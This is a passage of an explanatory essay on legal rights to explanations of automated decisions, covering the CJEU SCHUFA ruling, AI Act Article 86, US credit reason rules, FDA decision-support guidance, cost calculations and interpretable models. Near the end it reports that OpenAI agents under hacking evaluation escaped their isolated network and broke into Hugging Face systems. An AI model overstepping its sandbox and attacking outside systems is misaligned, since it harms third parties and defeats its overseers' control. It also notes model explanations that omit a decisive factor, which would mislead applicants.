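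The agency had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court found that this wasn't enough for her to understand her score. But the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the agency had met its obligation, even though it had added nothing to its explanation since the ruling, so CK went back to court.

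The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency should hand over. The expert's list included the data the agency had used about CK, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would have received the same value. To let her check all this, the expert also wanted the agency to list other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

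There was good reason to want a check. The information CK had received, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, but the phone company had relied on an assessment that apparently found she couldn't be trusted to pay €10 a month.

The CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the first judgment in her favour. It held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The court reasoned that people can't properly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it, which is close to Vredenburgh's argument from informed self-advocacy.

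The judges ruled that an explanation must be concise and intelligible, so more detail is not always better. A complex formula doesn't meet the requirement, and neither does a description of every step of the computation. Yampolskiy's mortgage system, which reports all 100 facts and every weight, would fail for the same reason. The applicant must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how.

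The court suggested that, for credit profiles, a national court could accept a counterfactual as sufficient, meaning an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The bank in the running example might therefore comply by telling the applicant that $5,000 less debt would have led to approval. But that could be true and still conceal that changing a sentence about religion would also have reversed the decision, and the ruling gives no rule for choosing between counterfactuals.

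The court also said that a company must explain its decisions even when the processing is complex. It didn't order companies to stop using models they can't explain, but a company that uses one for decisions of this kind risks breaking the law whenever a customer asks for an explanation. Under the GDPR, fines for violating people's data rights can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and authorities can also ban the processing.

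A company that wants to withhold information from a customer as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer can see. The same procedure applies when the information includes other people's data. An Austrian law generally denied access when it would reveal a business secret, but the CJEU held that EU law rules out such a blanket exception.

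The words "actually applied" come close to requiring a faithful explanation. A plausible account of CK's age and address wouldn't be enough if something else had decided her score. The Vienna court had also asked whether she must receive enough information to verify the explanation herself, since companies could otherwise give false ones. The CJEU gave her less. She has a right to check that her personal data are correct, and the agency must explain why its two results differed. The other scores that the expert wanted her to see would go to the authority or court first, and she might never see them. CK had grounds for suspicion only because the agency's information contradicted the refusal, and she would have had none if it had given a false explanation that fitted the refusal.

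### Decisions that a person makes with AI

These rulings may not help an applicant if a loan officer considers a model's estimate but actually makes the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers such decisions because it doesn't require full automation.

Under the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation from a deployer that based a decision on the output of an AI system the Act lists as high-risk. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The wording refers to the person's own view of the harm, so they presumably don't have to prove discrimination before asking for the information that might reveal it.

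Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including hiring, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. It covers assessing people's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud. Article 86 leaves out one category on the list, critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply, and EU or national law can create further exceptions. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so someone in CK's position would rely on the GDPR.

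The deployer has to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A bank might say that its model estimated a 22 percent risk of default, and that an officer reviewed the file and refused the loan because of the applicant's debts and new job. This would tell the applicant how much the officer relied on the machine, which an explanation under the GDPR might not. But the bank could give this answer without knowing why the model arrived at 22 percent. Article 86 contains nothing like the CJEU's phrase "actually applied", and it doesn't say whether the main elements of a decision include the main causes of the model's output.

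Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) notes in a manual for businesses that Article 86 doesn't tell companies in detail how to comply. The ministry considers an explanation often necessary before people can claim compensation or go to court. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, similarly argues that the information must enable consumers to challenge a decision effectively. If the courts read Article 86 with that purpose in mind, as the CJEU did with the GDPR, the bank's answer would probably have to include the reasons behind the estimate. No ruling has settled this yet.

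The start date is also confusing. Most of the AI Act, formally including Article 86, began to apply on 2 August 2026. A week earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI had come into force (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). It left Article 86 unchanged but postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that these include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. For the uses in Annex III, the postponed rules now start on 2 December 2027.

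Article 86 therefore seems to be in force but not yet to apply to any system. The more natural reading is that no system is legally high-risk under Annex III until the classification rules apply, so the right will have no practical effect before December 2027. An applicant could argue instead that a credit-scoring system is already "listed in Annex III", whatever the date of those rules.

Even then, many systems may be exempt. The amended Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Under the Official Journal of the European Union text, one lawful sale before the deadline is enough to exempt later copies of the same type and model. A bank that installs a scoring product in 2029 might therefore owe no explanation under Article 86 if the product first went on sale in 2027 and hasn't changed. This exemption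 should matter less for language models, which developers update often, although not every update will count as a significant change. Systems intended for use by public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

The Act has no exception for systems too opaque to explain. A deployer that couldn't give an explanation would break Article 86, and national rules on penalties would determine the consequences. From December 2027, the companies that supply high-risk systems must also make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. This duty could help applicants more than Article 86 does, because a bank can tell them only what it can find out.

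### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires a lender that takes "adverse action" to give the applicant specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for reasons. Adverse action includes refusing credit, withdrawing it, or changing the terms of an existing arrangement for the worse. The requirement applies regardless of how automated the decision was. A lender normally has to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the notice doesn't contain the reasons, the applicant has 60 days to ask for them.

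Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons and to be specific. Saying that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or didn't reach the required score isn't enough. The official commentary on the regulation advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It also says that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant wouldn't see its relevance. In the commentary's example, a lender that refused a loan because of the age of a car has to say so.

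But the lender doesn't have to explain in the notice how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of employment" without saying that the applicant's time in the job was too short. The applicant learns which factors to dispute, but not how much they would have to change. A European bank that gave a counterfactual, as the CJEU suggested, would offer much more practical advice, though it might name fewer of the factors that mattered.

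The commentary also lets lenders choose the reasons in different ways. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who barely passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for debt and 15 for time in the current job. If applicants who barely passed average 30 and 35, the applicant falls short by 10 points on debt and 20 on time in the job, so time in the job ranks first. If all applicants average 45 and 38, the shortfalls are 25 and 23, so debt ranks first. With only two factors, the notice would probably list both. With hundreds of factors and room for about four, the method can determine which ones the applicant is told about.

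Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, which is true of a traditional points system but not of a neural network. In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, published a circular about lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. The circular said the notice requirement applies to these lenders in full, and that a lender's failure to understand its own method is no defence. A lender can't lawfully use a model to refuse people credit if it can't give accurate reasons for the refusals.

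The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. This didn't change the law, because the circular had only interpreted it. The Act still requires specific reasons, Regulation B still requires accurate ones, and neither contains an exception for complicated models. Applicants can also sue without waiting for the CFPB, and a court can award compensation for actual losses and, in an individual case, up to $10,000 in punitive damages. However, the CFPB is no longer publicly committed to this reading. A lender might now try to persuade a court that a rough approximation of its model's reasons is accurate enough. It would have trouble explaining why a regulation that forbids lenders from telling applicants only that they failed a scoring system should allow lenders not to know why they failed.

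A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relies on a credit score it bought to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. This partly addresses the problem in the SCHUFA case by making the lender pass on information from the agency, whereas the CJEU made the agency answer for the score.

### Recommendations that a doctor can review

The US Food and Drug Administration's rules on explanation concern the doctor's understanding rather than the patient's. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the professional must be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software to diagnose or treat a patient.

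The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. The guidance recommends that the software or its labelling describe in plain language what the product is for, which patients it suits, what data and methods it bases its recommendations on, and how well it performed in testing. The software should also show the doctor the relevant facts about the patient and indicate if any are missing. A program that recommends a drug might cite the treatment guideline it follows and show the kidney test result that led it to suggest a lower dose.

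Software for emergencies is also unlikely to qualify for the exemption, however well its developer documents it, because a doctor who has to respond to an alarm within minutes can't work through the basis for it. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly falls outside the exemption even if it explains every result. In its 2026 revision, the FDA relaxed a different condition by saying that it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

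A developer can still sell a product that is too opaque for a doctor to review, but the FDA will treat it as a medical device. Depending on the risk, the developer may then have to show that the product is safe and effective before release. The law therefore lets developers choose between explanation and verification, much as London and Konrad and colleagues would want. But the review of approved AI devices suggested that verification may stop once the product is on sale.

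The exemption doesn't depend on a faithful account of the model's reasoning, because a justification is enough for a doctor to check the answer. If the program cites a guideline, the doctor can read it and judge whether the dose is right, even if the model reached its answer some other way. But the exemption assumes that doctors will do this check, and the research on links to sources suggests that people often don't.

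### Where the triggers differ

The four regimes apply in different circumstances. The European right to information about the logic involved can cover a fully automated decision even if it is an approval, while an American lender must give reasons for a refusal even if a person made the decision without a computer.

| Law | Effect on the person | Degree of automation | Adverse outcome needed? | Sector | Who must explain |
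|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Legal or similarly significant | Solely automated, including a score on which others draw strongly | No | Nearly all | Controller |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Legal or similarly significant | Any decision based on the system's output | Yes, in the person's view | Listed high-risk uses | Deployer |
| US credit law | Refusal or worse terms | Irrelevant | Yes | Credit | Lender |
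| FDA exemption | No set level | Advice to a professional | No | Medicine | Developer, to the professional |

Each of these rules leaves some people without a right to an explanation. The GDPR's test can exclude an applicant if an officer reviewed the case just carefully enough that the decision no longer counts as fully automated. American credit law doesn't help someone who gets the loan they asked for but would have been offered a better one if the model had treated them differently. The FDA's rules give patients no right to be told anything, although medical consent law may give them one.

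Most of the duties that individuals can invoke fall on the organisation that made the decision or supplied the score. The company that trained the language model inside a bank's system usually has no duty to the applicant, and even the laws that require developers of the most capable models to report on safety mainly benefit governments and the public. This makes some sense, because the bank chose the cutoff, holds the file and can reverse the refusal. But a bank that rents a model over the internet can't inspect its activations and may not see its full chain of thought. It can rerun the model with different facts, so counterfactuals are the easiest explanation for it to produce.

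The bank could also ask the model why it refused the applicant and paste the answer into a letter. None of these laws forbids that, but it would be a serious risk under American credit law or the GDPR, since both require the real reasons. If a lender sent the kind of explanation Arcuschin and colleagues found, which left out religion, it would unknowingly give an inaccurate reason, and the applicant would have no way to tell.

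A requirement to give the real reasons also does little if nobody tests them. Neither the GDPR nor Regulation B requires lenders to rerun applications with one detail changed before sending out their reasons, and authorities and courts usually look into the reasons only after someone complains. A footnote in the CFPB's 2022 circular came closest to requiring a test. It warned that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, that lenders must be able to validate those approximations, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models.

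## How could a threshold be set for decisions about people?

Current laws differ on what triggers a duty to explain. A more principled threshold would start from what explanations are useful for. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) looked for such a threshold by asking when people already owe each other explanations.

### When people owe explanations

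"Accountability of AI Under the Law: The Role of Explanation" identifies three conditions under which people are generally expected to explain a decision. First, the decision has to affect someone other than the person who made it. An investor who loses her own savings doesn't have to explain her strategy, but one who loses a client's savings may have to. Second, there must be some value in knowing whether the decision was a mistake, usually because someone could correct it, pay compensation or decide better next time. A casino would gain nothing from asking a lucky roulette player why he bet on red. Third, there must be some reason to suspect a mistake.

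A decision can arouse suspicion if it relies on something irrelevant, as when a surgeon postpones an operation because of the phase of the moon, or if it ignores something relevant, as when a lender refuses a loan without checking the applicant's credit report. Suspicion can also arise when two people with nearly identical files get different answers, or when the decision-maker has a motive to cheat. That motive is why company directors sometimes have to explain themselves even when nothing looks wrong.

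All three conditions are matters of degree, and none is decisive. Weak evidence of a mistake may be enough to call for an explanation if the harm is serious and easy to put right, and strong evidence may be enough even if the harm is minor. The cost of explaining also matters. Newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors don't, because they make fewer mistakes and their time is worth more.

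A refused loan clearly affects someone else, and a bank can reverse it. The need for suspicion is harder to meet, because most applicants, unlike CK, the phone customer in Vienna, have no information that contradicts their refusal. If applicants had to show grounds first, many of those with the best complaints would get no explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point to a partial solution in American law, which sometimes accepts statistics as sufficient grounds for requiring an explanation in areas such as employment and housing. By the same principle, a gap like the 3.7 points that Arcuschin and colleagues measured could oblige a bank to explain its refusals to people who have no evidence of their own.

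Timing is also a problem. A doctor can usually explain a diagnosis months later if a patient sues, so people can decide whether an explanation is worth the trouble when someone asks for one. An AI system may keep no record of what it did unless its designers planned for one. Before its model handles the first application, a bank therefore has to decide whether it will be able to explain refusals. Suspicion about a particular refusal can still help the bank decide later who receives an explanation.

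Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that, for now, AI systems should have to explain themselves wherever the law would require it of a person. A bank could not avoid a duty to explain a decision by leaving it to software, and products such as smart toasters would not have to explain what they do. But this approach would also carry over inconsistencies in the existing rules. American judges must explain a criminal sentence, while juries never have to explain a verdict, and the paper attributes some of this variation to "historical accident".

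### Adding up the costs

Another approach is to require explanations wherever they do more good than they cost. In an example with invented figures, a bank's model refuses 100,000 loans, and 4 percent of the refusals are wrong. Each uncorrected wrong refusal costs the applicant 2,000 euros, perhaps because they borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. Applicants get 5 percent of the wrong refusals corrected without explanations and 30 percent with them. Each explanation costs the bank 8 euros, and in 7 percent of the wrong refusals it misleads the applicant, who wastes 500 euros trying to fix the wrong thing.

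| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Corrected | 200 | 1,200 |
| Cost of the uncorrected ones | €7.60 million | €5.60 million |
| Cost of explaining | none | €0.80 million |
| Harm from misleading explanations | none | €0.14 million |
| Total | €7.60 million | €6.54 million |

Explaining the refusals produces a net gain of 1.06 million euros. In general, explanations pay for themselves when

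p × (g × L − m × h) > c

Here p is the share of refusals that are wrong, g is the increase in the share of these that are corrected, and L is the loss from an uncorrected error. The share of wrong refusals where the explanation misleads is m, the harm it does in those cases is h, and the cost of one explanation is c. In the example, the left side is 0.04 × (500 − 35) = 18.60 euros, well above the cost of 8 euros.

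The bank would probably not explain voluntarily, though, because it pays the 800,000 euros while the applicants receive the benefit of 1.86 million. That is a reason to make explanations compulsory even where their benefits clearly exceed their costs.

The gain could disappear if the bank had to switch to a less accurate model to explain its decisions. Each additional wrong refusal would cost 1,435 euros on average, since 70 percent would remain uncorrected and 7 percent would come with a misleading explanation. About 739 additional errors would wipe out the gain, which corresponds to a rise in the bank's error rate from 4 percent to about 4.74 percent.

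The sum also leaves out the 96,000 people whom the bank was right to refuse. They would receive explanations too, and might spend money or time acting on them. If the explanations misled 7 percent of these people at the same cost, the additional harm would be 3.36 million euros, and explaining would produce a net loss of 2.3 million. A rate of 2.2 percent would be enough to cancel the gain. Seven percent isn't especially pessimistic, since between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested misled every predictor. On the other hand, the sum also leaves out the possibility that a good explanation could help some of these people qualify for a loan later. The case for compulsory explanations depends heavily on whether the explanations are faithful.

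The bank could save money by explaining only when applicants ask. Suppose 20,000 people ask, including 3,000 of the 4,000 whom the bank wrongly refused. The net gain rises to 1.235 million euros, because the bank writes far fewer explanations and most of the people who need one still get it. But if wrongly refused applicants can't tell that something is wrong, perhaps only 1,000 of them will be among the 20,000 who ask. The gain then falls to 305,000 euros.

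Explanations are much harder to justify for film recommendations. If a streaming service makes 100,000 recommendations, 4 percent are bad and each bad one causes annoyance worth 0.10 euros, the total harm is 400 euros. Explanations that corrected an additional quarter of the errors would prevent 100 euros of harm, so they would be worthwhile only if each cost less than a tenth of a cent. Even if 40 percent of the recommendations were bad, the limit would be one cent. The service may still want to explain its suggestions, but there is no good reason to require it to.

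### Using a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks there is usually no need to choose between accuracy and explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argues that organisations making serious decisions should use models simple enough for people to read, instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards. A readable model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't misrepresent how the model works. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, notes that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and choosing online advertisements, where an occasional mistake hardly matters.

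Rudin's best example is a list of three rules offered as an alternative to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. An algorithm found the rules in data from Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list and COMPAS were about equally accurate on the Florida data. The list is also less prone to data-entry mistakes. If clerks make a mistake in 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one.

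The algorithm that produced the list looks for the model with the lowest value of

share of cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds another rule only if doing so reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list can take a lot of computation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep models sparse took significantly longer to train. For a bank, the extra computation is a minor expense compared with thousands of wrong refusals.

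Rudin also gives a reason to expect that good readable models exist. When data is limited, many different models are often almost equally accurate, even though they disagree about individual cases. The more such models there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. Rudin presents this as a likely explanation, not a proof. Disagreement about an applicant is also uncomfortable for the bank, because it means a refusal depends partly on which of several equally good models the bank happened to choose.

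Evidence on lending mostly supports Rudin. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) compared three kinds of model on loans from Lending Club, an American lending platform: XGBoost, a widely used opaque method that combines many decision trees; logistic regression, the traditional scoring formula; and a readable model that mostly adds up a separate curve for each fact, so that anyone can see how the risk changes with income. On balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on borrowers who defaulted and on those who repaid, the readable model scored 62.5 percent, XGBoost 62.0 percent and logistic regression 61.9 percent. A readable model also needed only ten facts about each applicant to do about as well as XGBoost did with more than eighty. But the researchers hadn't tried hard to optimise XGBoost, and none of the three models scored far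 above the 50 percent that guessing would achieve.

Reading the model also showed that it behaved oddly when Schwartz and colleagues let it combine income with loan size. It treated people with high salaries and small loans as more likely to default than people with low salaries and large loans. The researchers found that they could leave out all such combinations with almost no loss of accuracy.

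Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) report larger differences in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*. On credit data from Taiwan, they measured how often a model rates a borrower who will default as riskier than one who will repay. XGBoost did so 77.5 percent of the time and logistic regression 71.9 percent. On survey data from East Africa, where the task was to predict who had a bank account, the gap was only 1.9 points. The Taiwanese gap might well mean more than 0.74 points of extra wrong refusals, although the two measures don't convert directly. But logistic regression is an old, simple method, and newer readable models might have done better.

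Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stronger would ban an opaque model whenever a readable one performs equally well. The weaker would only require organisations to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule seems a good place to start, because the bank would have to find out how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model, and the cost calculation depends on that figure.

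### Whether the argument reaches language models

Readable models work best on data that fit in a table, such as income, debts and years in a job. A list of rules, for example, can't do what a language model does. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) supports using readable models where possible, but says that they are hard to build for text and images, and that the companies behind leading general-purpose models won't want to replace those models with simpler ones.

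Researchers have made some neural networks partly readable. Rudin describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical examples, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It was about as accurate as the opaque network it came from. For data in tables, *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a version of a large pretrained model that makes each prediction by taking a weighted average of past cases, and shows the weights. Its accuracy across 55 datasets was 82.88 percent, within 0.2 percent of the original's. A bank could use something similar to show an applicant which past borrowers counted most, though a neural network would still determine which borrowers were similar.

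But even without a readable language model, Rudin's argument applies to the bank's decision to use a language model at all. Most of what a lender needs to know fits in a table, and a sentence about religion can't affect a scorecard that has no entry for it, although something like an address could still act as a proxy. If the file includes letters or bank statements, a language model could extract facts, such as whether an employer has confirmed a salary, and pass them to a scorecard. A clerk could check each fact against the original document. The language model might still misread some people's letters more often than others', but this is much easier to test than its judgement of a whole application.

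The argument is much weaker when the decision depends on the meaning of a long text, such as a psychiatrist's notes or an asylum seeker's account. Turning such a text into a table could discard the details that matter most.

### What the sum leaves out

Under the cost calculation, the bank would stop giving explanations if the cost of each one rose from 8 euros to 19, even though nothing had changed for the applicants. That conflicts with the idea of a right, which a small saving for everyone else isn't enough to override. Vredenburgh's right to an explanation does depend on the cost being tolerable, but a cost can be tolerable even when it exceeds the benefit.

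The sum also doesn't show who suffers the errors. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 applicants whom the bank wrongly refused belong to one minority, and the explanations don't help them, so only the usual 5 percent get their refusals corrected. If 1,150 of the other 3,000 get theirs corrected, the total is still 1,200 and the net gain is still 1.06 million euros, so a bank that looked only at the total would not notice the difference between the two groups.

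Something like this could happen with the system that Kanziga and colleagues studied, which adds an opaque correction to a readable score. They measured how much of each result came from the readable score. On the East African data, the system classed 66 percent of rural people's results as relying heavily on the correction, compared with 48 percent for people in towns. The figures were 68 percent for people with no more than primary education and 36 percent for everyone else, while men and women hardly differed. Some of the difference comes from the measure, which tends to give people with low scores a low readable share. But if a lender used such a system, the people with the least schooling would be the most likely to get an explanation that left out much of what decided their case.

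Babic and colleagues conclude that people should have a right to a justification rather than an explanation. They imagine 100 patients waiting for kidneys. The 50 Black patients are young and healthy apart from needing a transplant, the 50 white patients are older and in poor health, and the algorithm puts all the white patients first. Tom, one of the Black patients, is 57th. Explaining how the algorithm calculated his position wouldn't make it fair. He needs to know whether there are good moral reasons for distributing kidneys this way.

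That is right about the queue as a whole, and it covers the unequal errors that the cost calculation ignores. It helps less with mistakes about individuals. Suppose the hospital adopts a policy that everyone accepts, but a clerk enters Tom's blood type incorrectly. The policy is still justified, but Tom is in the wrong place, and he needs to know what information the system used about him to discover the mistake. Another of the paper's examples supports explanation more than Babic and colleagues allow. They describe a transparent algorithm that lowers a patient's chances because the patient drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system doesn't guarantee trust in it, but a patient who couldn't see the rule would have no reason to object to it.

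### When people already know the acceptable reasons

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that whether an explanation is required depends on the decision, not on the person or machine that makes it. Robbins's daughter owes an explanation if she hits her brother, but "I don't know" is a fine answer if she is asked why she suddenly started dancing. Robbins thinks requiring all AI to be explicable is as misguided as requiring it of all children.

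Robbins sees a problem with explanations for serious decisions. Suppose a model refuses a loan and explains that the applicant is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. A loan officer can reject that explanation only if they know that height and skin colour are unacceptable reasons, and that debts and income are acceptable ones. Robbins asks why a bank that already knows the acceptable reasons wouldn't write them into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning.

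Babic and colleagues reply that people may know which factors should count without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to judge applicants only on their university grades and entrance test scores, but still need machine learning to find the combination that best identifies talented students. Similarly, the bank knows that debt matters but not whether it should add 3 or 6 points to an applicant's risk. People can also recognise that a reason is bad without being able to list every good one.

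These replies show that machine learning can be useful even when people know the acceptable reasons, but they don't show that the model has to be opaque. An algorithm can learn the weights of a scorecard, and the bank can then publish them. Robbins's catch therefore supports Rudin wherever a short list of factors is enough. It has less force where nobody can list the factors in advance. Robbins considers a medical system that bases a diagnosis partly on a patient's exact eye colour, a reason that a doctor could neither accept nor reject at first sight. Robbins would have researchers test whether eye colour matters and, if it does, write it into an ordinary program. That would work for one surprising factor, but probably not for thousands of faint patterns in a scan.

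Robbins also judges some medical uses too harmless to need explanations, but less convincingly. One example is a program that examines photographs of moles for signs of cancer. Robbins says the only consequence of a positive result is a biopsy, but a negative result can send someone with cancer home. Robbins acknowledges that the program works less well on dark skin, and correctly treats this as a question of performance rather than explanation. The program therefore still needs testing on every group of patients who will use it.

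### Giving the AI a different job

If the model must be opaque, the deployer can still choose what the model does. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) answers the objection that only results matter by arguing that an accurate system often fails to improve results once people have to work with it. In one cited study, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5 percent of the time on their own and 53.9 percent with help from an AI that was right 86 percent of the time. When the AI disagreed with them, they usually kept their first answer. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with an 85 percent accurate system did worse than those with a 75 percent accurate one because they relied on it and put in less effort.

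Buijsman expects good explanations to help people decide when to rely on a system, but admits that the usual kinds, such as rankings of factors, have made little difference in experiments. Buijsman suspects they failed because they didn't give people real understanding. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, since its defenders can say the same of any explanation that fails.

Buijsman's practical proposal, which doesn't depend on that theory, is that AI should support a decision without replacing the person who makes it, and that this person should be able to explain the decision without referring to the AI's output. One system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests which tests to run next instead of predicting whether the patient has the condition. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from test results that any doctor can interpret. In a Swedish trial of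 breast cancer screening, an AI and a radiologist examined each scan independently, and either could send the patient for further tests. At a health insurance company, an AI approves straightforward claims, and an employee who gets no help from the AI examines all the others, so every refusal is made by a person who has reasons for it.

These designs move the opacity to a step where it does less harm, but they don't remove it. If the sepsis system never suggests the right test, the doctor can explain the diagnosis without knowing what was missing. The insurance employees know they see only claims the AI didn't approve, which may make them more suspicious. If the AI sends more of one group's claims to the employees, that group will wait longer for its money.

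The bank could copy the insurer by letting the model approve loans and sending every likely refusal to an officer who doesn't see the estimated risk. This would cost more than writing explanations. If a review cost 30 euros, again an invented figure, 100,000 reviews would cost 3 million euros, and the officers would have to prevent 1,500 more of the 4,000 wrong refusals to justify the expense. The officers could also confabulate, as people do, but an applicant could question them about the file.

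### Questions for a deployer to ask

These arguments fit together better as a sequence than as a single test. A hospital, bank or public agency could ask the following questions before using a system:

1. Does the decision seriously affect someone who didn't make it? If not, explanations can be optional.
2. Could that person, or someone acting for them, use an explanation to correct the decision, contest it or plan ahead? If not, it may be enough to keep records for investigators.
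3. Can someone independently check each result before it does harm? If so, the person affected should hear the reasons for the result, but nobody needs to know how the model found it.
4. If not, would a readable model work about as well for every group of people it will judge? If so, the deployer should use it.
5. If no readable model is good enough, can a person make the decision for reasons of their own, with the AI in a supporting role?
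6. If the opaque model has to decide, can the deployer test its explanations, for instance by rerunning cases with one detail changed, and show that they hold up for every group? If not, the model shouldn't make this decision.
7. Is it better to send explanations to everyone or only to those who ask?

Cost comes last because it should affect how people get an explanation for a serious decision, not whether they can get one. A deployer that finds explanations too expensive can still use a simpler model or a human decision-maker. Konrad and colleagues' Verification Coverage would help with the third question because it sets out what an adequate check requires.

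A hospital program might recommend an antibiotic and a dose. The decision is serious, and the patient can use an explanation to refuse the drug or mention an allergy that isn't on file. The patient doesn't need an account of the neural network, because a doctor or pharmacist can check the dose against a guideline and the patient's kidney function. But the patient does need to hear what the drug is for, why the doctor prefers it to the alternatives, and which facts about the patient the choice depends on. If the check is too hard because the illness is rare or the notes are long, the hospital should see whether a readable model would work well enough. If not, it could have the program suggest tests and leave the prescription to the doctor.

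The insurer's arrangement would be risky in a hospital. If an AI wrongly approves an insurance claim, the company loses money, but if it wrongly approves a prescription, the patient may be hurt. The hospital therefore can't assume that only refusals need a person's attention.

Parole is different because, as with bail, nobody can check whether a decision to keep someone locked up was right. The stakes are high, and the prisoner can use an explanation to correct his record or to appeal. The next question in the sequence is about readable models. The three-rule list suggests that an opaque score has no advantage over a readable one, so unless tests on local prisoners show otherwise, the board should use a readable score or none.

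Even a readable score should only support the board's decision. Neither the three rules nor COMPAS accounts for how serious the current crime was, and a board that can read the rules will see that it has to consider this separately. The score also has to come with the data used to calculate it, since typing errors in COMPAS forms have sometimes decided bail outcomes.

A 19-year-old man with no previous offences would see from the rules that they predict his arrest because of his age and sex. That explanation is complete and faithful, but he can't do anything about either. He can still ask the board why it is fair to hold them against him, and the board would owe him a justification.

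## What should be required of AI agents that act on their own?

Rules about explaining decisions fit AI agents badly. They rely on people knowing that a decision was made against them and whom to ask for the reasons, as a prisoner who is refused parole does. But most of an agent's actions, such as running a program or visiting a website, aren't decisions about anyone in particular.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack software, inside a network that should have kept them off the public internet. The agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, but according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI's technical report says OpenAI detected suspicious activity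 on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. For a week after the attack, Hugging Face therefore didn't know whom to ask for an explanation, and OpenAI didn't know that it owed one.

The number of actions is also a problem. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that an early analysis by Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions. Hugging Face needed to know whose agents these were, what they were after, what they took and whether the attack was over, rather than to have every action explained. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes the general problem as AI multiplying consequential actions faster than institutions can learn to govern them.

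Kolt (2026) uses agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, to analyze AI agents and concludes that new technical and legal infrastructure is needed to make the agents visible and settle who is liable. Often nobody can ask for an explanation, so the duty to provide one has to begin without a request. It can apply before an agent starts work, while it is working and after something goes wrong.

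### Evidence before an agent starts

The EU already asks for evidence before release. Its AI Act regulates the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply. According to TNW, developers that have signed the code, including OpenAI, must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, by the time a model goes on the market. The report covers the developer's evaluations and safeguards, and the findings of external evaluators. It must include five randomly selected samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that outsiders can assess the work.

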